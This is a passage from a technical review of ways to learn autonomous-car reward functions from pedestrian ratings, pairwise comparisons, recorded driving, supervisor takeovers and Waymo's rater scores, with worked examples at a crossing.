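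After each crossing, participants rated perceived safety, trust, mental effort and several other qualities. Everyone saw the same first five designs, spread widely over the possible settings. For the remaining 15, a program fitted a statistical model to that person's ratings so far to predict their ratings of unseen designs. It then picked either a design with good predicted ratings or one whose rating was hard to predict. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, uses every earlier answer, unlike the Warwick rule.

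Perceived safety rose over the 20 rounds, while mental effort and the time people took to start crossing fell. Colley and colleagues think growing familiarity probably contributed to the rise in perceived safety, but how much it contributed can't be determined because all 37 participants used the adaptive system. Among the best designs, women gave lower safety ratings than men (1.53 against 2.10 on a scale from −3 to +3), though the two groups' designs did not differ detectably. The same settings can therefore leave one group feeling less safe, and averaging everyone's ratings would hide this difference.

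The same method could adjust how a car drives if a few settings controlled its behaviour, such as how far from the crossing it starts to brake and how much room it leaves. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) tunes settings like these in simulation, using simulated pedestrians and no human ratings. It measures the gap between the time when the car or pedestrian leaves the point where their paths cross and the time when the other arrives, and treats any gap under 1.5 s as critical. Tuning on the most dangerous encounters raised the shortest gap from 1.05 s to 1.80 s. With tuning on randomly chosen encounters, the shortest gap was only 1.23 s, although the average was higher. A study that collected ratings would probably also need to include difficult encounters on purpose, because a car tuned on easy ones could feel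 fine on average and still frighten people in difficult ones.

### Fitting a reward to ratings

Ratings can also be used to learn a reward function instead of to control it directly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) treats ratings as ordered classes, so it doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal. The program takes one trajectory from each class, calculates its return under the current reward function, and ranks the returns from 0 upwards. The error is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings, and training adjusts the reward function to reduce it.

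Suppose a pedestrian at the crossing rates the car that brakes at once as good (2), the car that brakes late as neutral (1) and a car that drives past without braking as bad (0). The designer wants to compare two candidates for D, the unpleasantness of an approach. One is how hard the car actually brakes. The other is the required deceleration from the previous section, which grows without limit for a car that never slows down.

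| Drive | Rating | Rank using actual braking | Rank using required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Brakes 15 m out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drives past | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Error | | 2 | 0 |

Actual braking fails as a measure because the car that ignores the pedestrian never brakes and so scores best. Three ratings are enough to reject this measure here, whereas the Warwick rule would only have changed its exponent.

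Kharyal and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, and in a study with human raters it did better than an earlier rating-based method, although the raters varied a lot. They prove that the raters' true reward function is always among the solutions if the ratings contain no errors and the formula can express what the raters care about. The Warwick reward fails the second condition because no combination of speed, distance to the destination and heading can represent closeness to a pedestrian. The method also lets the rating classes change during training, because people's standards shift as they see better or worse behaviour. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) instead converts the ratings into smoothed numerical values for the reward function to predict. That could use more of the information in each rating, but only if the steps on the scale are reasonably even.

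Pedestrians' ratings should determine only D, whichever method the designer chooses, because they leave out the passenger's delay, as crossing decisions do. The Warwick method let pedestrians' answers also rescale the terms for speed and progress, which mainly serve the passenger. To find w, somebody has to consider the pedestrian's fright and the passenger's delay together, for instance by choosing between two complete drives.

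## Learning the weights from pairwise comparisons

The missing weight w expresses a pedestrian's fright in seconds of delay. To estimate it, a designer can show people two complete drives that differ in delay and in how the car approaches the crossing, and ask which is better. One answer reveals only which drive that person prefers, but with a model of how people choose, the designer can combine many answers to estimate w and the remaining uncertainty.

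### Why ask for a comparison

Much of the work on driving starts from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which proposed comparisons because people struggle with the alternatives. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre on request or say how many points it deserves. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), contrasts the instruction to "rate the safety of this driving maneuver from 1 to 10" with asking which of two trajectories is safer. To give a rating, people have to decide what a 7 means and keep to that meaning for every later drive. In a comparison, they judge the two drives only against each other, so a strict respondent and a generous one can give the same answer.

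Demonstrations can also mislead about how people want a car to drive. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) recorded people in a driving simulator and later had them compare their own style with a more defensive and a more aggressive one. They tended to choose a more defensive style than their own while believing it was theirs.

Comparisons can take longer to give than labels. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a car in a simulated racing game. Comparing two short clips took about 7 seconds, while labelling a single frame as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.7 seconds. But once total feedback time passed 20 minutes, comparisons produced better driving than the same amount of time spent on labels. The result comes from one game and a three-way label,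 so it is only indirect evidence about scores from 1 to 10.

### From returns to choices

The usual model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person chooses trajectory A over trajectory B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B)))

G_A and G_B are the returns of the two trajectories under the person's own reward function. The curve is the same as in the logit model for crossing decisions, with V replaced by β times the difference in return.

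β measures how consistently the person picks the trajectory with the higher return. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks that trajectory. Many studies leave β out of the formula because doubling every weight has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling β. In the crossing example, each second of travel always subtracts one point from the return, which fixes the scale of the weights and leaves β as a separate quantity.

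### Updating a belief about w

Suppose the late approach is one unit more unpleasant than the early one. Early braking takes 2.5 seconds longer, so its return minus that of late braking is w − 2.5. Suppose also that the designer initially believes w is equally likely to be 1 or 5. This belief is the prior.

The designer shows someone the two drives, and the person chooses the one with early braking. With β = 1, a person whose w is 1 would give this answer with probability 0.18, and a person whose w is 5 would give it with probability 0.92. The designer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each w by the probability of this answer given that w, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

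| | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before asking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of choosing early braking | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Belief × probability | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Belief after one answer for early braking | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Belief after two such answers | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The updated belief becomes the prior for the next question. The calculation treats the two answers as independent, which is more plausible if they come from different people or different pairs of drives.

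The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.43 and 0.62, so one answer for early braking raises the belief in w = 5 to only 0.59. If w is 5, raising that belief to 0.96 takes two or three answers on average at β = 1 but about 40 at β = 0.2. A designer who assumes that people are more consistent than they are will therefore become confident too early.

The result also depends on the prior. This one gives no probability to w = 3, so no number of answers could lead to that value. Real studies allow a continuous range of weights for several features at once. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) represents the belief by a large random sample of weight combinations, redrawn as answers come in. Combinations that predict the answers well appear in the sample more often.

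### The respondent has to bear both costs

The calculation assumes that the person choosing cares about both the fright and the 2.5 seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb does not lose the passenger's time, so early braking is better for the pedestrian by the full w. A pedestrian with w = 1 would choose early braking 73% of the time, and one with w = 5 would choose it more than 99% of the time.

If the program still assumes that respondents weigh the delay, it will treat these choices as evidence that they would give up 2.5 seconds. With enough answers, it will assign almost all the probability to w = 5, even if every respondent has a w of 1. Answers from passengers who never feel the approach from the kerb would shift the probability towards w = 1 in the same way.

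Correcting the formula for pedestrians does not solve the problem. If delay plays no part in the choice, a respondent who steadily prefers early braking may find the late approach very unpleasant or may just be very consistent. The answers give no way to convert the unpleasantness into seconds of delay.

Pedestrians' comparisons, like their ratings, can therefore determine only the weights inside D. To find w, the designer could have the same volunteers stand at the kerb for some drives and ride as passengers for others, then ask which policy they would want on a street they use in both roles. Their answers would measure the rate at which each person trades off their own interests in the two roles. Comparisons cannot determine whether the same rate should apply between strangers, because that is the question of whose interests count.

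### Choosing the next question

The designer learns little from a comparison of two drives if everyone would give the same answer. Sadigh and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which a program constructs each new pair based on its current belief about the weights. In a simulated driving task, this found the right reward function faster than methods that did not select questions actively or did not construct new trajectories. They then ran a study with real users.

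Their rule is to remove as much of the belief as possible. An answer multiplies the belief in each weight by the probability of that answer, so it removes the rest. The program looks for the pair A and B that maximizes

min{ E[1 − P(A over B)], E[1 − P(B over A)] }

where E is the average over the current belief. Taking the smaller value guarantees progress whichever drive the person prefers.

Another rule is to maximize the information expected from the answer, measured in bits. A perfectly reliable answer gives one bit when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The table applies both rules to the crossing before anyone has answered, with β = 1.

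| Pair shown | Early chosen if w = 1 | Early chosen if w = 5 | Belief removed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking takes 2.5 s longer | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.46 bits |
| Early braking takes 3 s longer | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Early braking takes 10 s longer | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 bits |
| The same drive twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Neither rule selects the 10-second delay, which almost nobody would accept at either weight. But the removal rule, with these exact probabilities, gives the highest possible value to a pair of identical drives, for which both answers are equally likely. After one answer for early braking, the same weakness leads the removal rule to select a delay of 4.6 s, which someone with w = 5 would find almost as bad as the fright. Asking about that delay would yield 0.16 bits, while repeating the original question would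 yield 0.28. At β = 0.2, even the original question yields only 0.03 bits before any answers have been given.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues report in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that maximizing information has performed better in later work but can produce absurd questions. In one of their examples, the choice was between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. They instead selected two sets of weights that were both likely and clearly different, and showed the best drive for each. For a study with pedestrians, the designer should also exclude any drive that breaks the fixed rules on collisions and yielding.

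#### Waiting for the program

Computing a good question takes time, and the respondent has to wait for it. Bıyık and Sadigh reduce the waiting by preparing a batch of questions at once, but this requires more answers because the later questions in a batch cannot be based on the earlier replies. If the program takes the highest-scoring pairs, many will be nearly identical. One of Bıyık and Sadigh's remedies is to repeatedly find the two most similar pairs and drop the less informative one until the batch is the right size. With batches, researchers can also question many people in parallel.

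Two of the batch methods provably come close to the best one-at-a-time strategy, but the guarantee is loose. With batches of ten, they may need up to 23 times as many questions to remove 90% as much of the belief as the best strategy does.

Optimising clips to be informative is worthwhile only if it saves more of the respondents' time than it uses. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured this time for an earlier system, which needed more than three minutes of computation per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model. They instead had a person drive in a learned simulator for five minutes and drew clips from those drives at random. With the same kind of label, the cars trained on the random clips did slightly better, although the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06).

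### When the features are wrong

A designer can learn a reward function's feature weights from comparisons, but will not discover that a feature is missing without checking for it. Suppose the designer measures D by the time the car spends below a time to collision of 1.5 s. As the first section showed, both cars spend 3 s there, so the two approaches are equally unpleasant by this measure. The model then predicts that people will choose early braking 8% of the time, whatever the value of w. Even if nine people in ten choose it, the belief about w does not change, because both values of w predicted the answers equally badly.

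An incomplete list of features can also lead the program to put weight on the wrong feature. If the reward has a term for the passenger's comfort but none for the pedestrian, the program will fit the choices by giving hard braking a large penalty. The trained car will then brake gently on empty roads too, and may still pass close to people at speed. The designer can detect such failures by testing whether the learned reward predicts answers left out of training, including answers about different kinds of encounter.

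Assuming that a person's weights stay constant is sometimes a mistake. Basu describes a person who first wants the car to let another driver merge, then becomes frustrated with that driver and wants to overtake. A model with a single set of weights would treat this change as inconsistency. Basu proposed using linked series of comparisons to learn how preferences shift, but her user study did not find significantly different sets of weights within individuals.

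#### Adding a feature learned from the answers

Katz and colleagues tested what happens when the list of features is incomplete. In their simulation, a second car moved into the middle lane, and 15 licensed drivers chose how an automated car should respond. When the reward used only the designers' four features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car), the best drives for nearly all the participants were almost identical, as in Sadigh and colleagues' earlier study. This could mean that people want the same driving, or that the features are too crude to express their differences.

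To find out, they added a fifth feature computed by a small neural network trained on each person's answers. Each participant answered 100 actively chosen questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for selecting the best versions. On 75 further questions, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for all but one participant, whose answers the original features already predicted best. The best drives also became more varied, which suggests that the four features had hidden real differences.

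The learned feature still depended on the network's inputs, which included the distance between the two cars but not which was in front. The network therefore scored positions ahead of and behind the other car equally. With an added input for relative position along the road, one participant's network favored being ahead. A network that received only the distance to a pedestrian likewise could not distinguish an approaching car from a departing one. The program had also chosen its questions using only the four original features, so the questions were not selected to test for anything those features omitted.

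### Neural reward models and their appetite for data

A designer could use a neural network to learn the whole reward from comparisons, without hand-written features. The network calculates a return for each trajectory, the choice formula turns the two returns into a probability, and training adjusts the network to make the observed answers more likely. This avoids choosing the wrong features but requires far more answers. Even the single extra feature used by Katz and colleagues had about 600 parameters and was trained on only 70 answers, and they warn that a purely neural reward might need too much data.

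Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *HPTP*, compared the options on a related task. Two programs predicted vehicle paths in about 1,500 difficult scenes, and human labellers chose the set of predictions that was more varied while still following the driving rules. A reward model that learned only from the data predicted 69% of the choices, where guessing would get 50%. A smaller network given 44 engineered measurements predicted 78.5%, and a combination of the two reached 80%. Rahimi and Alahi attribute the first model's weak result to limited data. The percentages do not carry over to pedestrians, because the labellers were judging forecasts rather than how a car should behave, but designers' knowledge clearly helped at this scale.

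In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues model the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar trajectories tend to have similar rewards. The reward therefore does not have to be a weighted sum of features. The model could learn, for example, that an extra metre of clearance matters a lot when the car is close to a pedestrian and hardly at all when it is far away. Katz and colleagues point out that someone still has to design the features the model uses.

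A neural reward model can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. The racing car in Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiments still drove well when they changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. A reward model trained on pedestrians' answers might similarly associate fear with rain or a particular street. Rahimi and Alahi warn that a learned reward can have loopholes too, and they limit the danger by penalizing large departures from the original program's behaviour.

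A program that learns from comparisons can learn only the preferences expressed in the answers. In *A Leading Cruise Controller for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Autonomy*, Wen, Jian and He use the same Bayesian update to weigh an automated car's interests against those of the driver behind. The "expert" in their experiment is a rule that prefers whichever drive has an average time gap closer to 1.5 s, a target already built into the reward. The experiment therefore tests the software but provides no evidence about what people want.

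### Comparisons with reasons

Respondents supply more information per question when they also give a reason for their choice. After each comparison, Basu asked which feature was most responsible for the choice. With simulated respondents, the program found the true weights faster than with comparisons alone, even when the reasons contained errors. In a study with real people, most preferred the drives learned with the extra question. At the crossing, a reason could help separate the effects of early and gentle braking, which the experiments on braking could not do. However, people may misjudge their own reasons, as the experiment with a motionless bystander suggested.

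Kazantzidis and colleagues used reasons to give safety priority. A person watched two clips of the racing car and said whether each was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass. Only if both were safe did the person choose the better one. The answer set a target probability for the neural reward model:

- one clip safe, the other unsafe: 1 for the safe clip
- both safe, one better: 0.75 for the better clip
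- both safe and equally good, or both unsafe: 0.5

Under the choice formula with β = 1, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in return of 1.1 points. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two returns apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that this makes the learned reward prioritise safety, but the proof shows only that safety answers affect the model more strongly while its predictions are uncertain.

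The experiments are more convincing. After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, both with an "equal" option (p = 0.02) and without one (p = 0.004). It slowed down for bends and collected less reward than the car trained with the "equal" option. Plain comparisons had no obvious effect on safety compared with the simple labels. Each result is based on ten test drives.

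The method also tolerated some wrong answers. When the researchers altered 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons lost little performance. It failed when they altered more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips. Two labellers who answered the same pairs disagreed on only 2% of those with an unsafe clip, but on 23% of the others. However, it is fairly clear whether a car is on the grass. Pedestrians would probably disagree much more about whether a car's approach is safe, and the method tolerates few errors in answers about unsafe clips.

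On a track with potholes and other cars, the person also named the most serious hazard, and the researchers set a separate target for each hazard. Giving potholes priority over grass made the car avoid potholes but drive on the grass more often. Giving other cars a lower priority led to more collisions, which pushed the car into potholes. The targets reflect the priorities of the designer who chooses them, even though someone else gives the answers.

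At the crossing, a pedestrian might call the late approach unsafe and the early one safe. The procedure would stop there, without anyone weighing the passenger's 2.5 seconds. It would provide evidence for a limit on threatening approaches like the one proposed in an earlier section, and w would be used only to choose between approaches that people accept as safe.

### How many answers it takes

| Study | What the answers trained | Answers | Time per answer | Total time |
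|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Four weights and one neural feature, for each person | 100, plus 75 for testing | – | – |
| Rahimi and Alahi | A reward model for predicted paths | about 1,500 | 20 s | about 8 hours |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues, plain track | A neural reward with reasons | 500 | 7.9 s | 1.1 hours |
| The same, with potholes | A neural reward with reasons | 1,000 | 8.7 s | 2.4 hours |
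| The same, with potholes and cars | A neural reward with reasons | 1,500 | 9.1 s | 3.8 hours |

The figure for Rahimi and Alahi assumes one answer per scene. The studies had different tasks and standards of success, and each may have used more answers than it needed. Still, the number of answers needed grows quickly as the designer specifies less of the reward in advance.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient because each comparison can yield at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, they combine comparisons with demonstrations. Pedestrians cannot demonstrate how a car should approach them, but recorded driving could provide a rough prior that their answers then correct. Respondents can also indicate how strongly they prefer one option. In *Learning Reward Functions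 from Scale Feedback* (2021), such answers taught a simulated car's reward more effectively than plain choices, and the results of two studies with a real robot also favoured them. However, asking for strength of preference brings back some of the difficulty of using a scale.

None of these driving studies asked pedestrians how a car should approach them, which would take longer than having people compare clips on a screen. In the virtual-reality experiment at Leeds that varied light and speed, each participant experienced 66 approaches in about an hour and a half, enough for 33 comparisons. At that rate, the 100 answers that Katz and colleagues collected from each person would take about four and a half hours. A designer who wants answers from people who have physically faced the car will probably have to limit the number of features or pool many people's answers. Pooling can hide differences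 between groups, as averaging their ratings can.

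## Learning from driving records, takeovers and trained raters

Recorded driving is much easier to collect than comparisons from pedestrians, since every trip produces some. Companies can also have people supervise automated cars, or pay raters to score them. A designer can build a reward from any of these sources without asking pedestrians, but that reward reflects the preferences of whoever drove, supervised or scored.

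### Working backwards from recorded encounters

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which recorded behaviour was roughly optimal. Many reward functions fit the same recording. Basu notes that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every trajectory equally good.

The maximum-entropy form of the method narrows the choice. The program considers all the ways to spread probability over the possible trajectories that give the same average features as the recordings, such as the same average delay. Among these it picks the most even spread, which assumes nothing beyond the averages. The probability of a trajectory ξ is then

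P(ξ) = exp(G(ξ)) / Z

where G(ξ) is its return and Z is the sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To find the weights inside G, the program starts with a guess, compares the average features it predicts with the recorded ones, and adjusts the weights until they match.

Suppose that 100 human drivers approach the crossing in the example and have only two options. Thirty brake at once and 70 brake late. As in the previous section, the late approach is one unit more unpleasant, so early braking has a return w − 2.5 higher. With w = 5, the formula predicts that 92% of drivers brake early, which is far too many. The prediction matches the recorded 30% when

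w = 2.5 + ln(30/70) = 1.65

With two possible trajectories, the formula is the same as the comparison model with β = 1. A designer who assumed β = 0.2 would get w = −1.7 from the same recordings and conclude that drivers prefer to frighten people. The designer can't determine β from recordings of this one crossing, though recordings of crossings with different delays could help.

Even the value of 1.65 is weak evidence of pedestrians' own preferences. The drivers lost the 2.5 seconds and the pedestrians felt the fright, so the value reflects how much the drivers cared about pedestrians, or about being fined. Some of the 70 drivers may not have noticed anyone at the kerb, and the method would count their inattention as a willingness to frighten people.

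#### A recovered reward for time to collision

*Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking* (Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis) applies the maximum-entropy method to an encounter like the one in the example. In a virtual-reality experiment in Karlsruhe, a person stood at the kerb and wanted to cross where there was no marked crossing. A simulated car, controlled by either a human driver or an automated driving program, approached from the left.

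Orfanou and colleagues sorted each moment into one of seven states by time to collision, from under 0.5 s to over 4 s. The car had five possible actions: keeping its speed, smooth or harsh braking, and smooth or harsh acceleration. The recovered reward was higher in states with a longer time to collision. The paper presents this as the reward of the automated vehicle. If so, the apparent consideration for the pedestrian reflects the priorities of the engineers who wrote the driving program, and they could have reported those priorities directly.

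The states also included only time to collision, so the method could not have found that pedestrians' comfort, or even the car's behaviour, depended on speed or distance separately. The cars were also slow, averaging about 8 km/h and never exceeding 26 km/h.

Another problem with using this reward is that Orfanou and colleagues report each state's reward relative to that of the lowest state. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change how drives of equal length rank, but it can change the ranking when their lengths differ. In the crossing example, the early braker takes 2.5 seconds longer, all of it at more than 1.5 s to collision. If the lowest state's reward is set to 0, those extra seconds add to the early braker's return and make it the higher of the two. If the highest state's reward is set to 0, the same seconds reduce the early braker's return, and the late braker's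 is higher. A designer therefore has to fix the level before using the reward to rank the two cars. Orfanou and colleagues had not yet tested whether a car trained on this reward would drive like the recorded ones.

#### Rewards for both sides in four cities

Shoman, Lanzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform*, used a version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that infers a reward for the pedestrian as well as for the car. One program generates behaviour, another classifies behaviour as generated or recorded, and those classifications supply the reward. Each agent's behaviour can depend on what the others do. The researchers applied this method to encounters between automated vehicles and pedestrians in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, then compared simulated swerving, braking and acceleration with the real trajectories.

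Cars and pedestrians competed most in Las Vegas and least in Singapore. A reward learned in one city could preserve a local habit that pedestrians dislike. If cars in a city rarely yield, its recordings will show pedestrians waiting, and a program may infer that they prefer to wait. Shoman and colleagues find that yielding to pedestrians reduces the competition, so a designer might want to encourage yielding in Las Vegas instead of copying how drivers behave there now.

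The pedestrian's own reward seems closer to what the designer needs, but it is hard to recover from behaviour that mixes fear with hurry and habit. A program would wrongly infer from the crossings in the Leeds experiment on light and speed that people liked fast cars. Running across in terror could also produce the same trajectory as running to catch a bus.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

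Learning a car's reward from human drivers assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu's simulator study from the previous section tested this with 15 students, twelve of them aged 18 to 24. In the first session, each drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as merging and turning at traffic lights. In the second, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's. Basu measured how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car in front, where the car began braking and its speed in turns.

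The participants did not know that one of the styles was their own. People in a pilot had recognised their own driving by the simulator's stiff brake pedal, so Basu changed the scenery, the order of the tasks and the other cars, and smoothed out side-to-side wobbles. After each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). When each task was analyzed separately, the difference was significant on only two: a lane change around a slow car while another approached quickly, and a left turn at a traffic light.

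People were also poor at recognising their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own had a correlation of only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual driving, compared with 0.86 for the style they preferred. One participant who rode in a replay of their own driving complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The main test used about 60 pairs of scores from only 15 people, so its p-value probably overstates the certainty. The students also compared styles as passengers, and none of the tasks involved a pedestrian. Still, if drivers find their own style too aggressive when they aren't driving, it is hard to assume that people outside the car find it gentle enough. Preferences also varied significantly between tasks, so a driver's style on an expressway may be a poor guide to what that driver would want at a crossing.

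### What a takeover records

Another kind of data comes from supervisors taking control of an automated car. Learning from these takeovers appeals to people who find rewards hard to write. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 92% of expert practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their reward was not the best possible. The paper's method has no reward function.

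In a simulator, the car explores while a human expert watches and takes over whenever the car seems about to do something dangerous or poor. Training then works as follows:

1. At each takeover, the program stores the situation, the action the car had chosen and the action the expert took instead.
2. A neural network assigns a value to each action in each situation. Training raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the value of the car's.
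3. The program passes these values back to earlier moments. An action is worth the best value available in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a value of 1 at the takeover becomes 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier.
4. The car learns to pick the actions with the highest value.

The program also encourages the car to try varied actions and penalizes each takeover, to reduce the expert's work. It also penalizes disturbance to the traffic behind, which it predicts with a standard model of how drivers follow one another. Huang and colleagues report that this produced safer driving with less training data than several established methods. The method relies on an expert who rarely makes unsafe moves and rarely misses a dangerous move by the car, and Huang and colleagues consider one such expert enough.

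#### The supervisor's alarm

The method treats a takeover as dissatisfaction and the absence of one as approval. In the crossing example, suppose the supervisor takes over once stopping at the line would require braking harder than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s reaches that point 12.5 m from the line. The late braker starts to slow at 15 m and never needs more than 3.3 m/s², so the supervisor takes over neither car. The training data then label both approaches as acceptable, although the pedestrian may already have stepped back from the kerb.

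A more nervous supervisor would intervene sooner, but would still be responding to how the car's driving looks from the driver's seat or on a simulator screen. Supervisors are mainly there to prevent accidents and know they can stop the car with the controls in front of them. Pedestrians don't have that control and can't tell whether anybody is watching.

The takeover and disturbance costs could make this worse. Training penalises each takeover, which pushes the car to stay within the supervisor's tolerance but doesn't reward it for driving more gently than that. Braking early for someone at the kerb also slows the cars behind for longer. The disturbance cost would probably penalise the car for this delay, and nothing in the training represents the pedestrian.

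A designer could also let pedestrians send a signal that works like a takeover. In the headset experiment by Alam and colleagues, people pressed a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. A press could lower the value of what the car was doing at that moment, as a takeover does. It would not show the car what to do instead, so someone would have to supply a better action or let the car search for one.

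### Waymo's trained raters

Raters can judge trajectories that no car has driven, which neither recordings nor takeovers allow. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long in its full form. It covers rare and difficult situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. One of its eleven categories is for pedestrians who are hard to see, behave unexpectedly or do something unsafe near the car. The dataset probably excludes ordinary encounters, such as a car slowing for someone waiting at a crossing.

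For each rated segment, labellers find the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A computer model proposes up to 64 ways to drive the next five seconds, and software reduces these to a varied group of usually fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, at least one of which should be good driving. Each of the three starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault:

| Fault | Deduction |
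|---|---|
| Collision, near miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly conservative braking | 1 |
| Hesitating or making slow progress | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may subtract more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories always scored at least 6.

Waymo chose these deductions, which are weights like those in a reward function. Two minor faults lose as many points as one major fault, so a car that brakes too cautiously and then hesitates is marked down as much as one that has a near miss. No deduction covers frightening a pedestrian. In the crossing example, a rater might take 2 points from the car that brakes late for reacting too late, and 2 from the car that brakes early for overly conservative braking and slow progress, so both would score 8.

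Raters also know more than the pedestrian at the kerb. Their software draws the car's whole planned path and lets them move forwards in time to see what everyone else did next, so they know that the car that brakes late will stop, while the pedestrian has to guess. Whichever trajectory they are scoring, raters see the pedestrian's recorded reaction to the car that was really there. If a proposed trajectory would have made someone jump back, the raters would still see that person standing calmly at the kerb.

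### The Rater Feedback Score

Raters cannot score every trajectory a new driving program might produce, so Xu and colleagues score a trajectory by how closely it follows one of the three that raters have already scored. They call this the Rater Feedback Score. It compares positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead, and at each time a rated trajectory contributes

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for that trajectory, and m is the larger of two ratios: the lengthwise error divided by its tolerance, and the sideways error divided by its tolerance. The car gets the full s if m is at most 1. Above that, the score falls tenfold each time m increases by 1. The car gets the best of the three results at each time, and the program averages the scores for the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

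At 3 seconds the full tolerance is 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways, and at 5 seconds it is 7.2 m and 1.8 m. These are multiplied by a factor that depends on the initial speed v of the rated trajectory. The factor is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s, 1 from 11 m/s upwards, and in between

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4)/(11 − 1.4)

At 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h) it is 0.75, so the lengthwise tolerance is 3 m at 3 seconds and 5.4 m at 5 seconds. If a car at 3 seconds is 3.6 m away, measured lengthwise, from the position on a trajectory rated 10, then m is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The table gives scores for other errors, assuming that the error at 5 seconds is the same multiple of its tolerance and that no other rated trajectory is close.

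| Lengthwise error at 3 s | Score before the minimum | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 10 | 10 |
| 3.6 m | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 4.5 m | 3.2 | 4 |
| 6.0 m | 1.0 | 4 |

#### What the tolerance permits at a crossing

If the trajectory rated 10 stops 3 m before the pedestrian's path, a car that stops 3 m farther on, with its front bumper at that path, also scores 10. Near a pedestrian, that difference can turn a polite stop into a threatening one. The tolerance makes sense for comparing forecasts of whole manoeuvres, because a harmless difference of a metre on an open road shouldn't lower a forecast's score.

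The score partly distinguishes the two cars in the running example. Both start at 10 m/s, and at that speed the lengthwise tolerance is about 3.8 m at 3 seconds and 6.8 m at 5 seconds. The late braker is 5.2 m ahead of the early braker at both times. If raters give the early approach a 10 and no other rated trajectory is close, the late braker scores 4.2 at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, an average of 7.1. But the formula ignores the direction of the error. If the raters had given their 10 to the late approach, the early braker would lose the same 2.9 points, even though its approach is gentler.

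Combining the rated trajectories can also give a car a higher score than the raters gave the trajectory it copied. Suppose the raters give the early approach 10 and the late one 8. A car that copies the late approach exactly gets 8 at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds it is within the tolerance of the early approach and gets 10, so it averages 9.

#### What the minimum of 4 hides

Some minimum score is reasonable for a trajectory far from all three rated ones, because nobody has judged it and it may be good. But the same minimum applies to a trajectory that raters found terrible, so a car that exactly copies a trajectory rated 1 can score 4, the same as one that turns harmlessly into an empty side street.

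The minimum score of 4 can change which policy looks better on average. Suppose one policy scores 10 in nine scenes and hits a pedestrian in the tenth, while another scores 9 in all ten. The first averages (9 × 10 + 4)/10 = 9.4 and the second 9. Without the minimum, scoring the collision at 0 would make them equal, and a negative score would put the second ahead. Collisions therefore need a separate rule here, for the same reason as in the first draft of the reward.

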